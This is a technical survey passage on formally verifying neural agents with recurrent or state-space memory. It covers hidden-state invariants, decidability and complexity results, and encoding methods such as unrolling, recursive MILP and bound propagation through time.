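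An agent's hidden state may carry more information than the task needs, even when it is clear what that information is. In *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (2026), agents learned by imitation to carry a cue through a corridor. Most of the agents that succeeded with a one-bit cue carried exactly one bit, but some carried up to 1.5 bits. A verifier has to account for the extra information too, because it may affect a later action.

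Some added coordinates are easier to interpret. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) pairs the state of the controlled system with the controller's current command. The designer chose the set of possible commands and knows what each one does, so this coordinate has a known range and meaning.

Some hidden values have a known range. The output h of an LSTM lies between −1 and 1 because it is the product of a gate and a tanh. For a linear memory h′ = ah + u, with a fixed decay factor a between 0 and 1 and inputs u between −ε and ε, the results of Xie and Alanwar give an interval from −ε/(1 − a) to ε/(1 − a) that the state can never leave once inside. Other memories have no fixed range. *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) gives an example in which a memory unit adds up inputs of at most 3, so the best bound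 on its value at step t is 3(t − 1).

A proof needs more than a range for the hidden state h, because a range does not specify which values of h occur with which states of the environment. In a closed loop, the bound on the inputs may itself depend on the agent behaving correctly. The verifier therefore has to search for a useful invariant with little guidance. Since no algorithm can find one in every case, Jacoby and colleagues search only among formulas of a preset form.

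### A cue, a corridor and a turn

The T-maze illustrates this difficulty. In the version that Tao and colleagues use, the observation is a list of zeros and ones. Two entries show the cue, but only in the first cell, and the others show whether the agent is in the corridor or at the junction. The agent earns 4 points for turning to the correct side and loses 0.1 for turning to the wrong side.

Suppose an agent stores h = −1 for a left cue and h = +1 for a right cue. It then walks 20 steps, and at each one its memory changes by

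h′ = 0.9h + e,

where e is a disturbance between −ε and ε, such as sensor noise that leaks into the memory. At the junction the agent turns left if h is negative and right if h is positive. Does it always turn the right way?

Write g for the cue, −1 or +1. After 20 steps,

h = 0.9²⁰g + (e₂₀ + 0.9e₁₉ + 0.9²e₁₈ + … + 0.9¹⁹e₁).

The first term is what survives of the cue, and its size is 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.122. The bracket is largest when every disturbance has size ε and the same sign, and it then comes to

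ε(1 − 0.9²⁰)/(1 − 0.9) ≈ 8.78ε.

The agent turns correctly under every permitted disturbance only if 8.78ε is less than 0.122, so ε must be below about 0.0138.

| ε | Range of h at the junction | Always turns right? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.078 to 0.165 | yes |
| 0.01 | 0.034 to 0.209 | yes |
| 0.02 | −0.054 to 0.297 | no |

Every value in these ranges is possible. Xie and Alanwar prove that intervals stay exact over time for a single number with this kind of update, as long as the disturbances at different steps are independent. The failure at ε = 0.02 is therefore real. A disturbance of −0.02 at every step sends the agent left after a right cue. Random testing would probably miss this failure, because fewer than one run in 40,000 would end in a wrong turn if the disturbances were independent and uniformly distributed.

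Suppose a verifier examines only the junction. The observation there is the same after either cue, and the network turns left for some values of h and right for others, as it should. A second agent is identical except that it stores the cues the wrong way round, +1 for left and −1 for right. Its network responds to the junction in the same way, but without disturbances it always turns the wrong way. The verifier cannot tell the two agents apart, because they differ only in what they wrote into memory 20 steps earlier.

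It does not help to bound h at the junction if the verifier loses track of the cue. For ε = 0.01, h lies between −0.209 and 0.209 when both cues are possible. If the verifier combines this range freely with the two cues, it has to consider a right cue together with h = −0.1, and the result is "unknown". The proof needs a condition that connects the memory to both the cue and the distance walked. After t steps,

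gh ≥ 0.9ᵗ − 10ε(1 − 0.9ᵗ).

This holds at the start, where gh = 1. If it holds after t steps, it also holds after t + 1, because a step multiplies gh by 0.9 and then lowers it by at most ε. The agent is sure to turn correctly as long as the right-hand side is positive. For ε = 0.01, the right-hand side is positive only for corridors of up to 22 steps.

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, keep each old hidden state paired with the new input that arises from the same starting state, at every layer and step. The resulting set of pairs is never larger than the set a verifier gets by combining every hidden state in one range with every input in the other. Their method produces a set of states of the controlled system, but it has to track the hidden states to compute that set.

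### The formal definition

Hosseini and colleagues define a *memoryful neural multi-agent system*, which describes one or more agents with memory in a shared environment. For a single agent, the definition comes down to three rules, in which x is the environment's state, o is the observation and the subscript t counts steps:

oₜ = obs(xₜ)
(aₜ, hₜ₊₁) = r(oₜ, hₜ)
xₜ₊₁ ∈ τ(xₜ, aₜ).

The function obs determines what the agent sees, r is the policy, and τ gives the possible next states. With several agents, each has its own obs, r and hidden state, and τ depends on all their actions. In that case, h stands for all their hidden states together. The definition also specifies a set X₀ of initial environment states and a set H₀ of initial hidden states.

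One step takes a joint state (x, h) to any pair (x′, h′) with x′ in τ(x, a). A run is an infinite sequence of joint states linked by such steps, starting in X₀ × H₀. The specification still concerns only x, but an inductive invariant is a set of joint states.

In the T-maze example, x consists of the cue, the agent's position and the current disturbance. The disturbance is part of x because obs and r are functions, so only τ can allow more than one outcome. The requirement that the agent end up in the arm on the side of the cue is a statement about x.

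An earlier paper, *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues, 2019), describes runs without hidden states by defining the agent as a function from its whole sequence of observations to an action. This description agrees with the one that includes the hidden state h when the memory starts from a known value, which is zero in the paper's networks, because the observations then determine h. But the sequence of observations grows with every step, so for runs of unlimited length only the joint state gives the verifier a space of fixed dimension.

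Memory accounts for most of that dimension. The physical state of CartPole is four numbers, two positions and two velocities, while the policies that Hosseini and colleagues verified on it had 16 or 32 hidden numbers. In a task where four agents must cover four landmarks, the agents' positions take up eight numbers and their hidden states take up 64.

### The objection that memory only adds dimensions

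A control engineer might reply that none of this is new, because the agent's memory can be treated as part of the plant, meaning the system under control. The controller is then a memoryless function that takes h and the observation and returns h′ and the action. *Synthesis of anisotropic suboptimal controllers by convex optimization* (2011) calls this step well known and uses it to reduce the design of a controller with memory to the design of one without. Similarly, in verification, *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems* (2018) presents a method for feed-forward controllers and notes that it also applies to recurrent ones, although the verification queries become more complex.

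The objection is correct about the form of the problem. The joint state is the state of an enlarged plant, and any sound method for memoryless controllers remains sound when applied to that plant. Such a method can also work well in practice. In *Recurrent Neural Network Controllers Synthesis with Stability Guarantees for Partially Observed Systems* (2021), Gu, Yin and colleagues stack the plant's state and the hidden state into one vector ζ. They look for a matrix P such that ζᵀPζ shrinks by a fixed factor at every step, which proves that the system settles at its target. An optimiser chooses the entries of P, so no one has to interpret the hidden numbers.

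How much computation the extra dimensions add depends on the method. For CartPole with 32 hidden numbers, the joint state has 36 dimensions, and a symmetric matrix P has 666 distinct entries, a manageable increase from the 10 needed for the physical state alone. A method that divides each dimension into ten intervals would need 10³⁶ cells instead of 10⁴. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies this exponential growth as the reason methods that convert a recurrent policy into a finite automaton work only for small networks. It concludes that current methods cannot effectively verify recurrent policies in reinforcement learning. That conclusion is too sweeping, since Hosseini and colleagues have verified such policies, though only small ones.

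The success of Gu and colleagues does not carry over to every requirement. Their proof shows that the whole vector ζ shrinks towards zero, so the memory fades along with the plant's deviation from its target. An agent in the T-maze must instead keep two memories apart until it turns. Gu and colleagues also adjust the controller during training so that it always meets their stability condition, which a verifier who receives a finished network cannot do.

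The objection also leaves out what engineers know about a plant before they begin. A water level has units, physical limits and a sensor, and the laws that govern it suggest which invariants to try. The difference is one of degree, since a plant can also have awkward internal variables that may not appear in the specification, but a trained memory can consist entirely of such variables.

### The objection that the environment can be a memory

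A second objection is that hidden state does not seem to be the real source of the difficulty, because an agent without internal memory can store information in the environment instead. In *Learning Policies with External Memory*, Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling trained memoryless policies that could set and clear an external bit. In one task, a cart travels between a loading point and an unloading point and cannot see whether it is carrying anything. It can solve the task by setting the bit when it unloads, clearing it when it loads, and using the bit to choose its direction.

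Agents can also come to rely on such aids without any special actions for writing. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) define an artifact as an observation that guarantees that another observation came earlier. A folded page corner, for example, shows that the reader has already opened the book to that page. They prove that an observation can be removed from a history containing an artifact without losing any information about what comes next. In their experiments, agents learned to find a goal on a grid. A simple agent with 16 weights per action and a visible path to the goal earned more reward than one with 64 weights per action and no path. The experiments measure memory by the number of trainable weights, so they show that a visible path can replace part of the network, but not that it can replace a hidden state.

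The objection shows that history can matter without a recurrent network, and that the boundary between agent and environment is partly a convention. A verifier can treat the cart's bit as hidden state or as part of x, but has to track it either way.

Hidden state changes how much the verifier knows about the stored information. A single bit has two values, and the cart's designer knows what each is for. An agent that remembers a left cue by walking along the left wall stores it in its sideways position y. The proof then needs a condition such as gy > 0, which has the same form as gh > 0 in the T-maze example. But y is a distance in metres, the walls limit it, and an engineer can measure it and refer to it in the specification.

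If an agent has no memory, the state x still determines everything that can happen next, provided the environment model includes every mark the agent responds to. Martin and colleagues found that their agents came to rely on visible paths even though no training objective rewarded this, so a modeller may not know which marks to include. If a delivery robot has learned to follow its own tyre tracks, a proof that assumes a clean floor does not apply to the robot once it has left tracks.

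## What can be decided, and at what cost

A question is decidable if some algorithm always finishes and gives the correct answer. For agents and environments built from piecewise-linear functions, bounded specifications are decidable but unbounded ones are not. This difference can arise even without hidden state, because a memoryless agent can store unlimited information in a suitable environment.

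### Bounded requirements

A verifier can treat several steps of a closed loop much as it treats one. It unrolls the loop by writing out a copy of the policy and the environment for each step and feeding the new state and memory from each copy into the next. Hosseini and colleagues calculate that if one step needs m variables, t steps need at most (t + 1)m. The hidden state adds variables and equations of the same kind as the rest.

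The verifier then adds the negation of the whole requirement and looks for a single run that satisfies everything. Take the memoryless tank policy, with starting levels between 2 and 8, and this requirement:

"The level is above 5.5 after one step, or below 5.5 after two steps."

A run violates the requirement if x₁ ≤ 5.5 and x₂ ≥ 5.5. The level after one step, x₁, is never below 3, and if it is between 3 and 5.5, the policy fills the tank to 6. At least 1 unit then drains, so x₂ is at most 5. No run meets both conditions, so the requirement holds.

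Checking the two halves separately would not have shown this, because neither half holds in every run. Some runs have a level of 4 after one step, which violates the first half, and others go from 8 to 7 to 6, which violates the second. If the requirement is changed to "above 6.5 after one step, or below 4.5 after two", each half still fails in some run, but now the whole requirement fails too, because the level can be 5 after both steps. The separate answers are the same in both examples, so we cannot tell from them whether every run satisfies at least one half. Similarly, a requirement that fails in some runs may hold in others, so its failure does not show that its negation holds in every run.

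Hosseini and colleagues' decidability proof for bounded LTL makes this mistake. It reduces a formula to inequalities at single steps, shows that each is decidable over all runs, and then combines the answers with "and", "or" and "not". The theorem is still true, because the verifier can encode the negated formula over one unrolled run. If the negation contains an "or", a yes-or-no variable selects which part the run must satisfy. Solvers do not accept strict inequalities such as x₂ > 5.5 directly, but they can maximise the margin by which the run satisfies the inequality and check whether that margin is positive.

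The problem is decidable because it splits into finitely many cases. Once every ReLU is set to on or off and every other yes-or-no choice is fixed, only linear inequalities remain, and an algorithm can decide exactly whether they have a solution. But n ReLUs over t steps have up to 2ⁿᵗ on-off patterns. For 64 ReLUs and ten steps, that is 2⁶⁴⁰, or about 10¹⁹². Solvers rule out most patterns without examining them, but no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case.

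Verifying even one pass through a ReLU network is hard. Guy Katz and colleagues showed that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input in one region leads to an output in another, where linear inequalities describe both regions. This means that a proposed solution is quick to check, but finding one is as hard as for any problem whose solutions are quick to check. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) reports that later work had to repair details of the proof.

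The theorem on bounded LTL does not cover LSTMs, GRUs or selective state-space models with continuous observations, because their updates are not piecewise linear. For these agents, it applies only to a piecewise-linear approximation.

### Unbounded requirements

Checking whether a recurrent network satisfies an unbounded LTL property is undecidable because such a network can carry out any computation. The standard model of computation is the Turing machine, which follows a finite table of rules and has unlimited memory. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every Turing machine, whether it eventually halts. If a network can imitate any Turing machine, no algorithm can determine in every case whether the network eventually gives a particular output.

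A network of fixed size can store a Turing machine's unlimited tape in the digits of a number. Suppose the tape uses the digits 0, 1 and 2, and a hidden number h = 0.21 stores the digits 2 and 1. To put a 1 in front, the network computes (h + 1)/10 = 0.121. To remove the 1, it computes 10 × 0.121 − 1 = 0.21. Two such numbers can hold the parts of the tape to the left and right of the machine's current position. The construction needs unlimited precision, since every new symbol adds a digit.

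Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved in the 1990s that networks with rational weights can simulate any Turing machine. *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* (Siegelmann, 1992) describes a single network of about 1,000 units that can compute anything a Turing machine can. A version from 1995 needed 886 units and simulated one step of the machine per network step. Its units pass on values between 0 and 1 unchanged and clip values outside that range to 0 or 1. The network first reads its whole input and then computes for as long as it needs.

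Networks that process language usually have no extra time to compute, because they produce an output after every symbol. *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (Chen, Gilroy and colleagues, 2017) studies ReLU networks of this type, which assign a probability to each possible next symbol. It proves that several basic questions are still undecidable, including whether two networks give the same probabilities to all strings, and whether a network's probabilities for all finite strings add up to 1. Finding the most probable string is also undecidable in general, but NP-complete if the string's length is limited to a polynomial in the size of the problem.

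Hosseini and colleagues show that verifying agents with recurrent ReLU policies is undecidable in general. Their agent sees the whole state of the environment, and its policy simulates a Turing machine. The environment copies each action into its next state. The specification is that the first number in the action eventually exceeds a threshold c between 0 and 1, and deciding whether this happens would solve the halting problem.

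Undecidability limits proofs of safety more than it limits the search for counterexamples. In a piecewise-linear system, a search through more and more steps eventually finds any violation of "always safe", but it never ends if the system is safe. No algorithm can recognise every safe system, because running it alongside this search would decide whether any given system is safe, which is undecidable. Many individual systems can still be proved safe, as the tank was with its invariant.

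### Does memory make the difference?

Hosseini and colleagues chose an environment that copies the action into its next state. With that environment, the agent does not need a hidden state. If a feed-forward network N computes the action and the environment copies it, then

xₜ₊₁ = N(xₜ),

which is the equation of a recurrent network without outside input. The environment's state does the work of the hidden state.

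Schilling and Zimmermann use such an environment to prove undecidability for memoryless ReLU controllers. They simulate a two-counter machine, which has a numbered list of instructions and two whole-number counters. An instruction can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 if the counter is above zero, or jump to another line if it is zero. These machines are simple, but their halting problem is undecidable.

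The state of the simulation is three numbers: the current line p and the counters c₀ and c₁. The network first has to detect which line is current. For whole numbers, one way to do this is

s = ReLU(p − l + 1) − 2·ReLU(p − l) + ReLU(p − l − 1),

which is 1 if p = l and 0 otherwise. If line l says "add 1 to c₀", the network can compute c₀ + s, which changes the counter only when that line is current. There is a small subnetwork for each instruction except the final "stop". All of them run at once, and those for the other lines return their inputs unchanged. With k instructions in total, the network adds up the outputs of the k − 1 subnetworks and subtracts k − 2 copies of the input, which leaves the updated values.

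The system reaches the "stop" line from (0, 0, 0) if and only if the machine halts. The network has only three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers, and all its weights are whole numbers. One hidden layer is enough if the state may have more dimensions. Schilling and Zimmermann had already proved a similar result for decision-tree controllers, so the difficulty also arises without neural networks.

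Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge an earlier undecidability result for memoryless agents but reject its proof. The proof represents a tape as decimal digits and extracts the first digit by multiplying by 10 and rounding down. They object that a ReLU network can compute only continuous functions, while the rounding function jumps at every whole number.

They are right that no ReLU network can round down every number between 0 and 3. But the proof needs the correct result only for numbers that represent a tape. As the tape contains only the digits 0, 1 and 2, the number x to be rounded lies between 0 and 0.223, between 1 and 1.223, or between 2 and 2.223. The continuous function

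2 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(3x − 1)) − ReLU(1 − ReLU(3x − 4))

equals 0, 1 and 2 on these three ranges. It fails only in the gaps between them, where it gives 1.5 for x = 1.5, for example. The earlier proof was therefore wrong to describe its network as rounding down in general, but the argument survives. The proof by Schilling and Zimmermann avoids the issue because it uses only whole numbers.

The two kinds of agent do differ when the environment has finitely many states. A verifier can then evaluate a memoryless policy once for each state, list every possible transition, and give the list to an ordinary model checker. All of LTL is decidable in this setting.

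The same environment does not make verification decidable when the policy is recurrent and has unlimited precision. Suppose the environment has two states, "running" and "halted", and the policy simulates a two-counter machine in its hidden state. When the machine stops, the policy sends a signal that changes the environment to "halted". Whether the environment ever reaches "halted" is undecidable. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) reports a related result about networks that read strings. No algorithm can decide in general whether a finite automaton accepts at least one string to which a ReLU recurrent network gives a weight above a threshold.

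| Environment | Memoryless ReLU policy | Recurrent ReLU policy, unlimited precision |
|---|---|---|
| Finitely many states | decidable | undecidable |
| Real-valued, piecewise linear | undecidable | undecidable |

For a memoryless agent, whether unbounded LTL is decidable depends on what the environment can store, but a recurrent agent has unlimited storage of its own even in the simplest environment.

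### State-space models as checkers of a computation

Alsmann and Lange proved that it is undecidable whether a state-space model accepts at least one input sequence. The sequence is made of letters from a finite list, and the model accepts it if the last output is 1. This is an open-loop problem because the user may choose the sequence freely. The problem is undecidable even though the model's update is linear, and a layer with fixed coefficients can add to a counter but cannot make the next addition depend on whether the counter is zero.

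Their proof uses two-counter machines again, under the name of Minsky machines. The model does not run the machine. Instead, the input sequence spells out a supposed run, and the model checks whether it is genuine. Each letter gives an action and the machine's new state. Three layers do the checking:

1. The first layer keeps the counters. It adds 1 for each "add" letter, subtracts 1 for each "subtract" letter and otherwise leaves the totals alone.
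2. The second layer recovers the machine's previous state, which it needs to check that the transition is allowed. A feed-forward network then outputs 0 for a valid step and 1 for an invalid one. A step is also invalid if it makes a counter negative, or tests for zero when the counter is not zero.
3. The third layer adds up the errors. The model accepts if the total is zero and the last letter names the machine's final state.

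The second layer has to remember what happened one step ago with a linear update. For each machine state, it receives x = 1 if the machine is in that state and x = 0 if not, and computes

h′ = h/4 + x.

The value of h′ then lies in one of four separate ranges:

| Previous x | Current x | Range of h′ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 1/12 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/4 to 1/3 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 to 13/12 |
| 1 | 1 | 5/4 to 4/3 |

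Everything older than one step changes h′ too little to move it from one range to another, so a ReLU network can recover the previous value from h′. The gaps between ranges are wide enough that this part still works when values are rounded to six bits.

As an example, take a machine that starts in state S, adds 1 to a counter and moves to state A. In A, it subtracts 1 and stays there if the counter is above zero, and otherwise moves to the final state F. This sequence describes its real run:

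| Letter | Counter | Previous state | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| add 1, now in A | 1 | S | 0 |
| subtract 1, now in A | 0 | A | 0 |
| test for zero, now in F | 0 | A | 0 |

If we leave out the second letter, the counter is 1 when it is tested for zero, so the error is 1 and the model rejects the sequence. In general, the model accepts some sequence exactly when the machine has a run that reaches its final state, so an algorithm that could always decide whether the model accepts any sequence would solve the halting problem.

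All three layers have constant, diagonal matrices, so the result applies to models with fixed coefficients as well as to selective ones. Alsmann and Lange showed that the problem remains undecidable even when precision grows only logarithmically with input length. This is enough precision for a counter, which is at most n after n steps and so needs only about log₂ n bits, or 20 bits for a million steps.

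A similar construction works for an agent in a closed loop, although the theorem is not about agents. The environment returns each action to the agent as its next observation. The agent's state-space layer updates the counters, and the feed-forward network after it selects the next letter based on the last letter and whether the relevant counter is zero. The environment thus supplies the feedback that the linear layer lacks. The environment needs only one state per letter, yet it is undecidable whether the agent ever produces the final state F.

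### Limits that make the problem decidable

Acceptance becomes decidable if the input has a maximum length or if every number has a fixed number of bits. Its complexity depends on how the limit is written, because time and memory are measured relative to the size of the problem's description. A length of one million takes 20 digits in binary but a million tally marks in unary, so a unary limit makes the problem look easier.

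The table gives the results of Alsmann and Lange. It separates models with constant coefficients from diagonal models, in which the coefficients may depend on the input and each hidden number has its own decay factor. PSPACE contains the problems solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the description, although solving them may take exponential time. NEXPTIME allows exponentially more time than NP, and EXPSPACE allows exponentially more memory than PSPACE. A problem is "hard" for a class if it is at least as hard as every problem in the class, and "complete" if it is also in the class itself.

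| Restriction | Constant coefficients | Diagonal |
|---|---|---|
| None | undecidable | undecidable |
| Logarithmic precision | undecidable | undecidable |
| Maximum length, in unary | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Maximum length, in binary | NP-hard, in NEXPTIME | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |
| Constant number of bits | in PSPACE | PSPACE-complete (six bits or more) |
| Number of bits given in unary | NP-hard, in PSPACE | PSPACE-complete |
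| Number of bits given in binary | NP-hard, in EXPSPACE | PSPACE-hard, in EXPSPACE |

When the maximum sequence length is written in unary, the problem is in NP because one can guess a sequence and quickly run the model on it. The problem is also NP-hard, even if the model's memory only does addition. Alsmann and Lange show this using a puzzle in which one must select columns of a table that add up to a given target. Each letter names a column. The hidden state adds up the selected columns and counts how often each one appears, and the output network checks that the total is right and that no column appears twice.

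The PSPACE result for fixed precision depends on the fact that memory states repeat in long sequences. A model with L layers, d hidden numbers per layer and b bits per number has at most 2ᴸᵈᵇ different memory states. If a sequence puts the model in the same state twice, removing the letters between the two occurrences does not change the final output. So if the model accepts any sequence, it accepts one of at most exponential length, and Alsmann and Lange give the bound as 2²ᴸᵈᵇ. A search can build this sequence letter by letter while storing only the current state and a step counter, so it needs little memory even if the sequence is long.

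For the matching lower bound, they translate formulas of LTL over finite sequences into diagonal models. Each part of the formula has its own layer or pair of layers, and the model reads the sequence backwards because it can remember the past but cannot see the future. For "p until q", with p and q equal to 1 when they hold and 0 when they do not, the update is

h′ = min(1, p·h + q).

The value becomes 1 when q holds and stays 1 as long as p holds at each earlier step. Deciding whether such a formula can be satisfied is PSPACE-complete, so the same difficulty applies to the model.

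The update multiplies the old state by p, which comes from the current input, so it requires a selective layer. For models with constant coefficients, Alsmann and Lange could prove only NP-hardness, and they left open whether verifying these models is easier.

### Which patterns a finite memory can recognise

In *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics*, Alsmann, Noori and Lange (2026) examine which patterns in a sequence the different models can recognise. They use past-time LTL, with the operators "yesterday" (one step ago), "previously" (at some earlier point or now) and "since". For instance, "the level has stayed below 8 since the last alarm" means that there was an alarm and that the level has been below 8 at every later step. The properties expressible in this logic are called star-free.

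Diagonal models with fixed precision can provably recognise every star-free property. However, they cannot recognise whether a sequence of identical letters has even length. This property is not star-free, but it is regular, which means that a machine with finitely many states can recognise it. Two states are enough if the machine switches between them at every letter.

The proof assumes that decay factors are not negative. If the same input repeats, each hidden number in the first layer follows a rule h′ = ah + u with constant a and u, so it can only keep rising, keep falling or stay the same. Because it has finitely many possible values, it must eventually stop changing. The next layer then receives a constant input, so the same argument applies to it and to every layer above. The output becomes constant, and the model can no longer distinguish odd from even lengths.

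Suppose an agent has to alternate between two pumps at every step while its gauge shows the same reading. The theorem implies that a diagonal model with fixed precision and non-negative factors cannot do this indefinitely, however well it is trained. It can if its observation includes which pump ran last, because the environment then stores the missing bit. The theorem does not cover Mamba-3's rotating memory, because a rotation by 180° is multiplication by −1 and the theorem assumes non-negative factors.

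A layer with constant coefficients can count steps in cycles if its matrices don't have to be diagonal. For a cycle of two, it swaps two hidden numbers at every step, starting from (1, 0). Alsmann and colleagues suspect that such models cannot express "since" but have not proved it. The table summarises what each kind of model is known to recognise with fixed precision.

| Memory | Properties it can recognise |
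|---|---|
| Diagonal state-space model | all star-free properties |
| State-space model with constant coefficients | combinations of "yesterday", "previously" and position in a cycle |
| State-space model with both kinds of layer | all star-free properties, with position in a cycle added |
| Recurrent network | all regular properties |

The last row comes from a comparison by Alsmann, Noori and Lange in *Words and Temporal Graphs*. A recurrent network can recognise all regular properties because its nonlinear update can reproduce the transition table of any finite automaton. The comparison says that diagonal models recognise exactly the star-free properties, but the fuller paper attributes this result to earlier work and says that it holds only under certain restrictions. With logarithmic precision, a diagonal model can also count, so it can check, for example, that a sequence consists of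 some number of a's followed by equally many b's and then equally many c's.

Selective state-space models recognize a narrower range of patterns than recurrent networks, but this does not make them easier to verify in the worst case. The PSPACE-hardness proof needs only star-free properties. A fixed-precision recurrent network also has finitely many memory states, so the same letter-by-letter search solves its acceptance problem within PSPACE.

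### Finite hardware

Every real controller runs on a computer with a fixed number of bits, so it cannot hold the arbitrarily long numbers that the undecidability proofs require. If the model of the environment is also finite, the combined system has finitely many states, and a model checker can in principle decide any LTL specification.

The number of states is still enormous. A policy with 32 hidden numbers of 32 bits each has 2¹⁰²⁴ possible memory states, or about 10³⁰⁸, before counting those of the environment. Even 16 four-bit numbers have 2⁶⁴ possible states, and a computer checking a billion per second would take 585 years to go through them. Eight four-bit numbers would take about four seconds. Finiteness alone therefore makes exhaustive checking practical only for very small memories.

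The verification problem is PSPACE-complete even for diagonal models with six-bit numbers, so no known method is fast on all of them. Many real systems do have structure that lets model checkers avoid listing every state. Limiting the number of steps does not remove the difficulty. When Hosseini and colleagues checked bounded specifications for two and four agents, the running time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps, although they tested no more than nine.

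Finite arithmetic also makes some of the mathematics harder, because when a computer rounds after every operation, (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c). Alsmann and colleagues give this as one reason their conjecture about "since" is difficult to prove. Rounding can also cause a state-space model to produce slightly different hidden states when it processes a sequence in parallel during training than when it acts one step at a time. A proof about the exact behaviour of the deployed agent has to use the order of operations in the deployed code.

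## Proving properties over a fixed number of steps

If an agent and its environment are built from piecewise-linear functions, a verifier can always decide whether a requirement holds over a fixed number of steps, although it may need exponential time. In practice, the time depends heavily on how the verifier encodes the agent's memory for the solver. The three main methods for recurrent agents, all published since 2019, search for a run that breaks the requirement, but the later ones give the solver fewer variables and fewer undecided yes-or-no choices.

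### Unrolling into a feed-forward network

Tools for verifying feed-forward networks already existed when Akintunde and colleagues began their work, so they converted the recurrent network into a feed-forward one. If the memory starts at zero, the hidden state after three observations is

h₃ = ReLU(Wx₃ + U·ReLU(Wx₂ + U·ReLU(Wx₁))).

Unrolling a recurrent network over three observations gives a three-layer network whose layers share the same weights. For any fixed number of observations, the recurrent network and its unrolled version give the same output.

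An ordinary feed-forward network receives all its inputs at the first layer, but here x₃ enters only at the third, so the earlier layers have to carry it along unchanged. Akintunde and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. "Input on start" multiplies every observation by W at the beginning and carries the results. "Input on demand" carries the raw observations and multiplies each one at the step that uses it. In their experiment, an observation had two numbers and the hidden state had 16, so input on start carried 16 numbers for each observation not yet used, while input on demand carried two.

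In a closed loop, the verifier must compute an action at every step, and this method adds a complete unrolled network for each action. Eight steps therefore require eight networks, of lengths 1 to 8, which together contain 36 copies of the recurrent layer. The number of variables rose from 273 for one step to 4,970 for eight steps with input on demand, and to 11,130 with input on start.

The method can check whether a condition holds after k steps, or whether one condition holds until another does, within k steps. For "until" requirements, the solver follows only the runs that have not yet met the second condition. For example, the memoryless tank policy, with starting levels from 2 to 8, may be required to keep the level below 10 until it is 5 or lower, within three steps. The runs still above 5 have levels of up to 8 at the start, up to 7 after one step and up to 6 after two. By the third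 step, every run has reached 5 or lower without first reaching 10, so the requirement holds.

Akintunde and colleagues tested the method on an agent that tries to keep a pendulum upright by pushing it left or right. The pendulum started upright or leaning slightly to the right, and the requirement was that it lean no more than an angle ε to the left after n steps. For three steps and ε = π/70, or about 0.045 radians, the solver found a counterexample in 0.125 seconds with input on demand. The pendulum started exactly upright, and the agent kept pushing it left until it leaned 0.046 radians to the left.

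Input on demand was faster in every test with four or more steps. The largest difference came at eight steps with ε = π/10, where input on demand took 0.7 seconds and input on start took 693 seconds. However, the pendulum agent was small, and a larger policy made unrolling far slower.

### One copy of the network per step

Much of an unrolled program is repetition. The network for step 8 recalculates the hidden states of steps 1 to 7, which the program already contains. Hosseini and Lomuscio (2023), in *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, avoid this by making the hidden state itself a set of variables in the mixed-integer program. The constraints for step t are then

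hₜ = ReLU(Wxₜ + Uhₜ₋₁ + b),

where hₜ₋₁ refers to variables that are already there. Eight steps need eight copies of the recurrent layer instead of 36, and the program does not have to carry waiting observations from layer to layer. To check a ninth step, the verifier adds one more copy. The encoding also allows several recurrent layers, each of which takes its own previous state and the current output of the layer below.

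This method, recursive MILP, is exact, like unrolling, and it still needs a yes-or-no variable for each undetermined ReLU at every step.

### Bound propagation through time

Hosseini and colleagues therefore first try a method they call bound propagation through time, which takes much less computation. It starts with an interval for each number in the joint state and calculates intervals that are certain to contain the values one step later. These become the starting intervals for the next step. Each step takes about the same amount of computation, however many came before.

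They illustrate the method with a small recurrent network whose memory is a single number z:

z′ = ReLU(ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + z).

In this example, x₁ and x₂ can be any numbers between 0 and 1 at each step, z starts at 0, and there is no environment. Is z certain to be at most 2 after two steps, and after three?

The difference x₂ − x₁ lies between −1 and 1, so the first inner ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, and the second inner ReLU leaves it unchanged. The boxes therefore allow z to rise by as much as 1 − 0 = 1 at each step, so its upper bound is 1 after one step, 2 after two and 3 after three. This proves the requirement for two steps, but the answer for three is "unknown".

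In fact, z never leaves 0. If x₂ is at least x₁, the two inner terms come to

(x₂ − x₁) − (x₁ + x₂) = −2x₁,

which is never positive. If x₂ is less than x₁, the first term is 0 and the total is −(x₁ + x₂), which is never positive either. The box calculation goes wrong because it combines the largest value of the first term with the smallest value of the second. The first requires x₂ = 1 and the second requires x₂ = 0, but separate intervals do not record that both terms use the same inputs. The error then enters the memory, and each further step adds to it.

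Hosseini and colleagues also allow linear bounds, which preserve part of this relation. For s between −1 and 1, ReLU(s) is never above the straight line (s + 1)/2. The two inner terms together are therefore at most

(x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 − (x₁ + x₂) = ½ − 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂,

which is never more than ½. With this bound, z can rise by only half a unit per step.

| Step | Upper bound from boxes | Upper bound from linear bounds | True value |
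|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |

Linear bounds prove that z is at most 2 for up to four steps, but at the fifth step the bound is 2.5, so the answer is again "unknown". *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) says that such relaxations are often used because exact methods are computationally limited.

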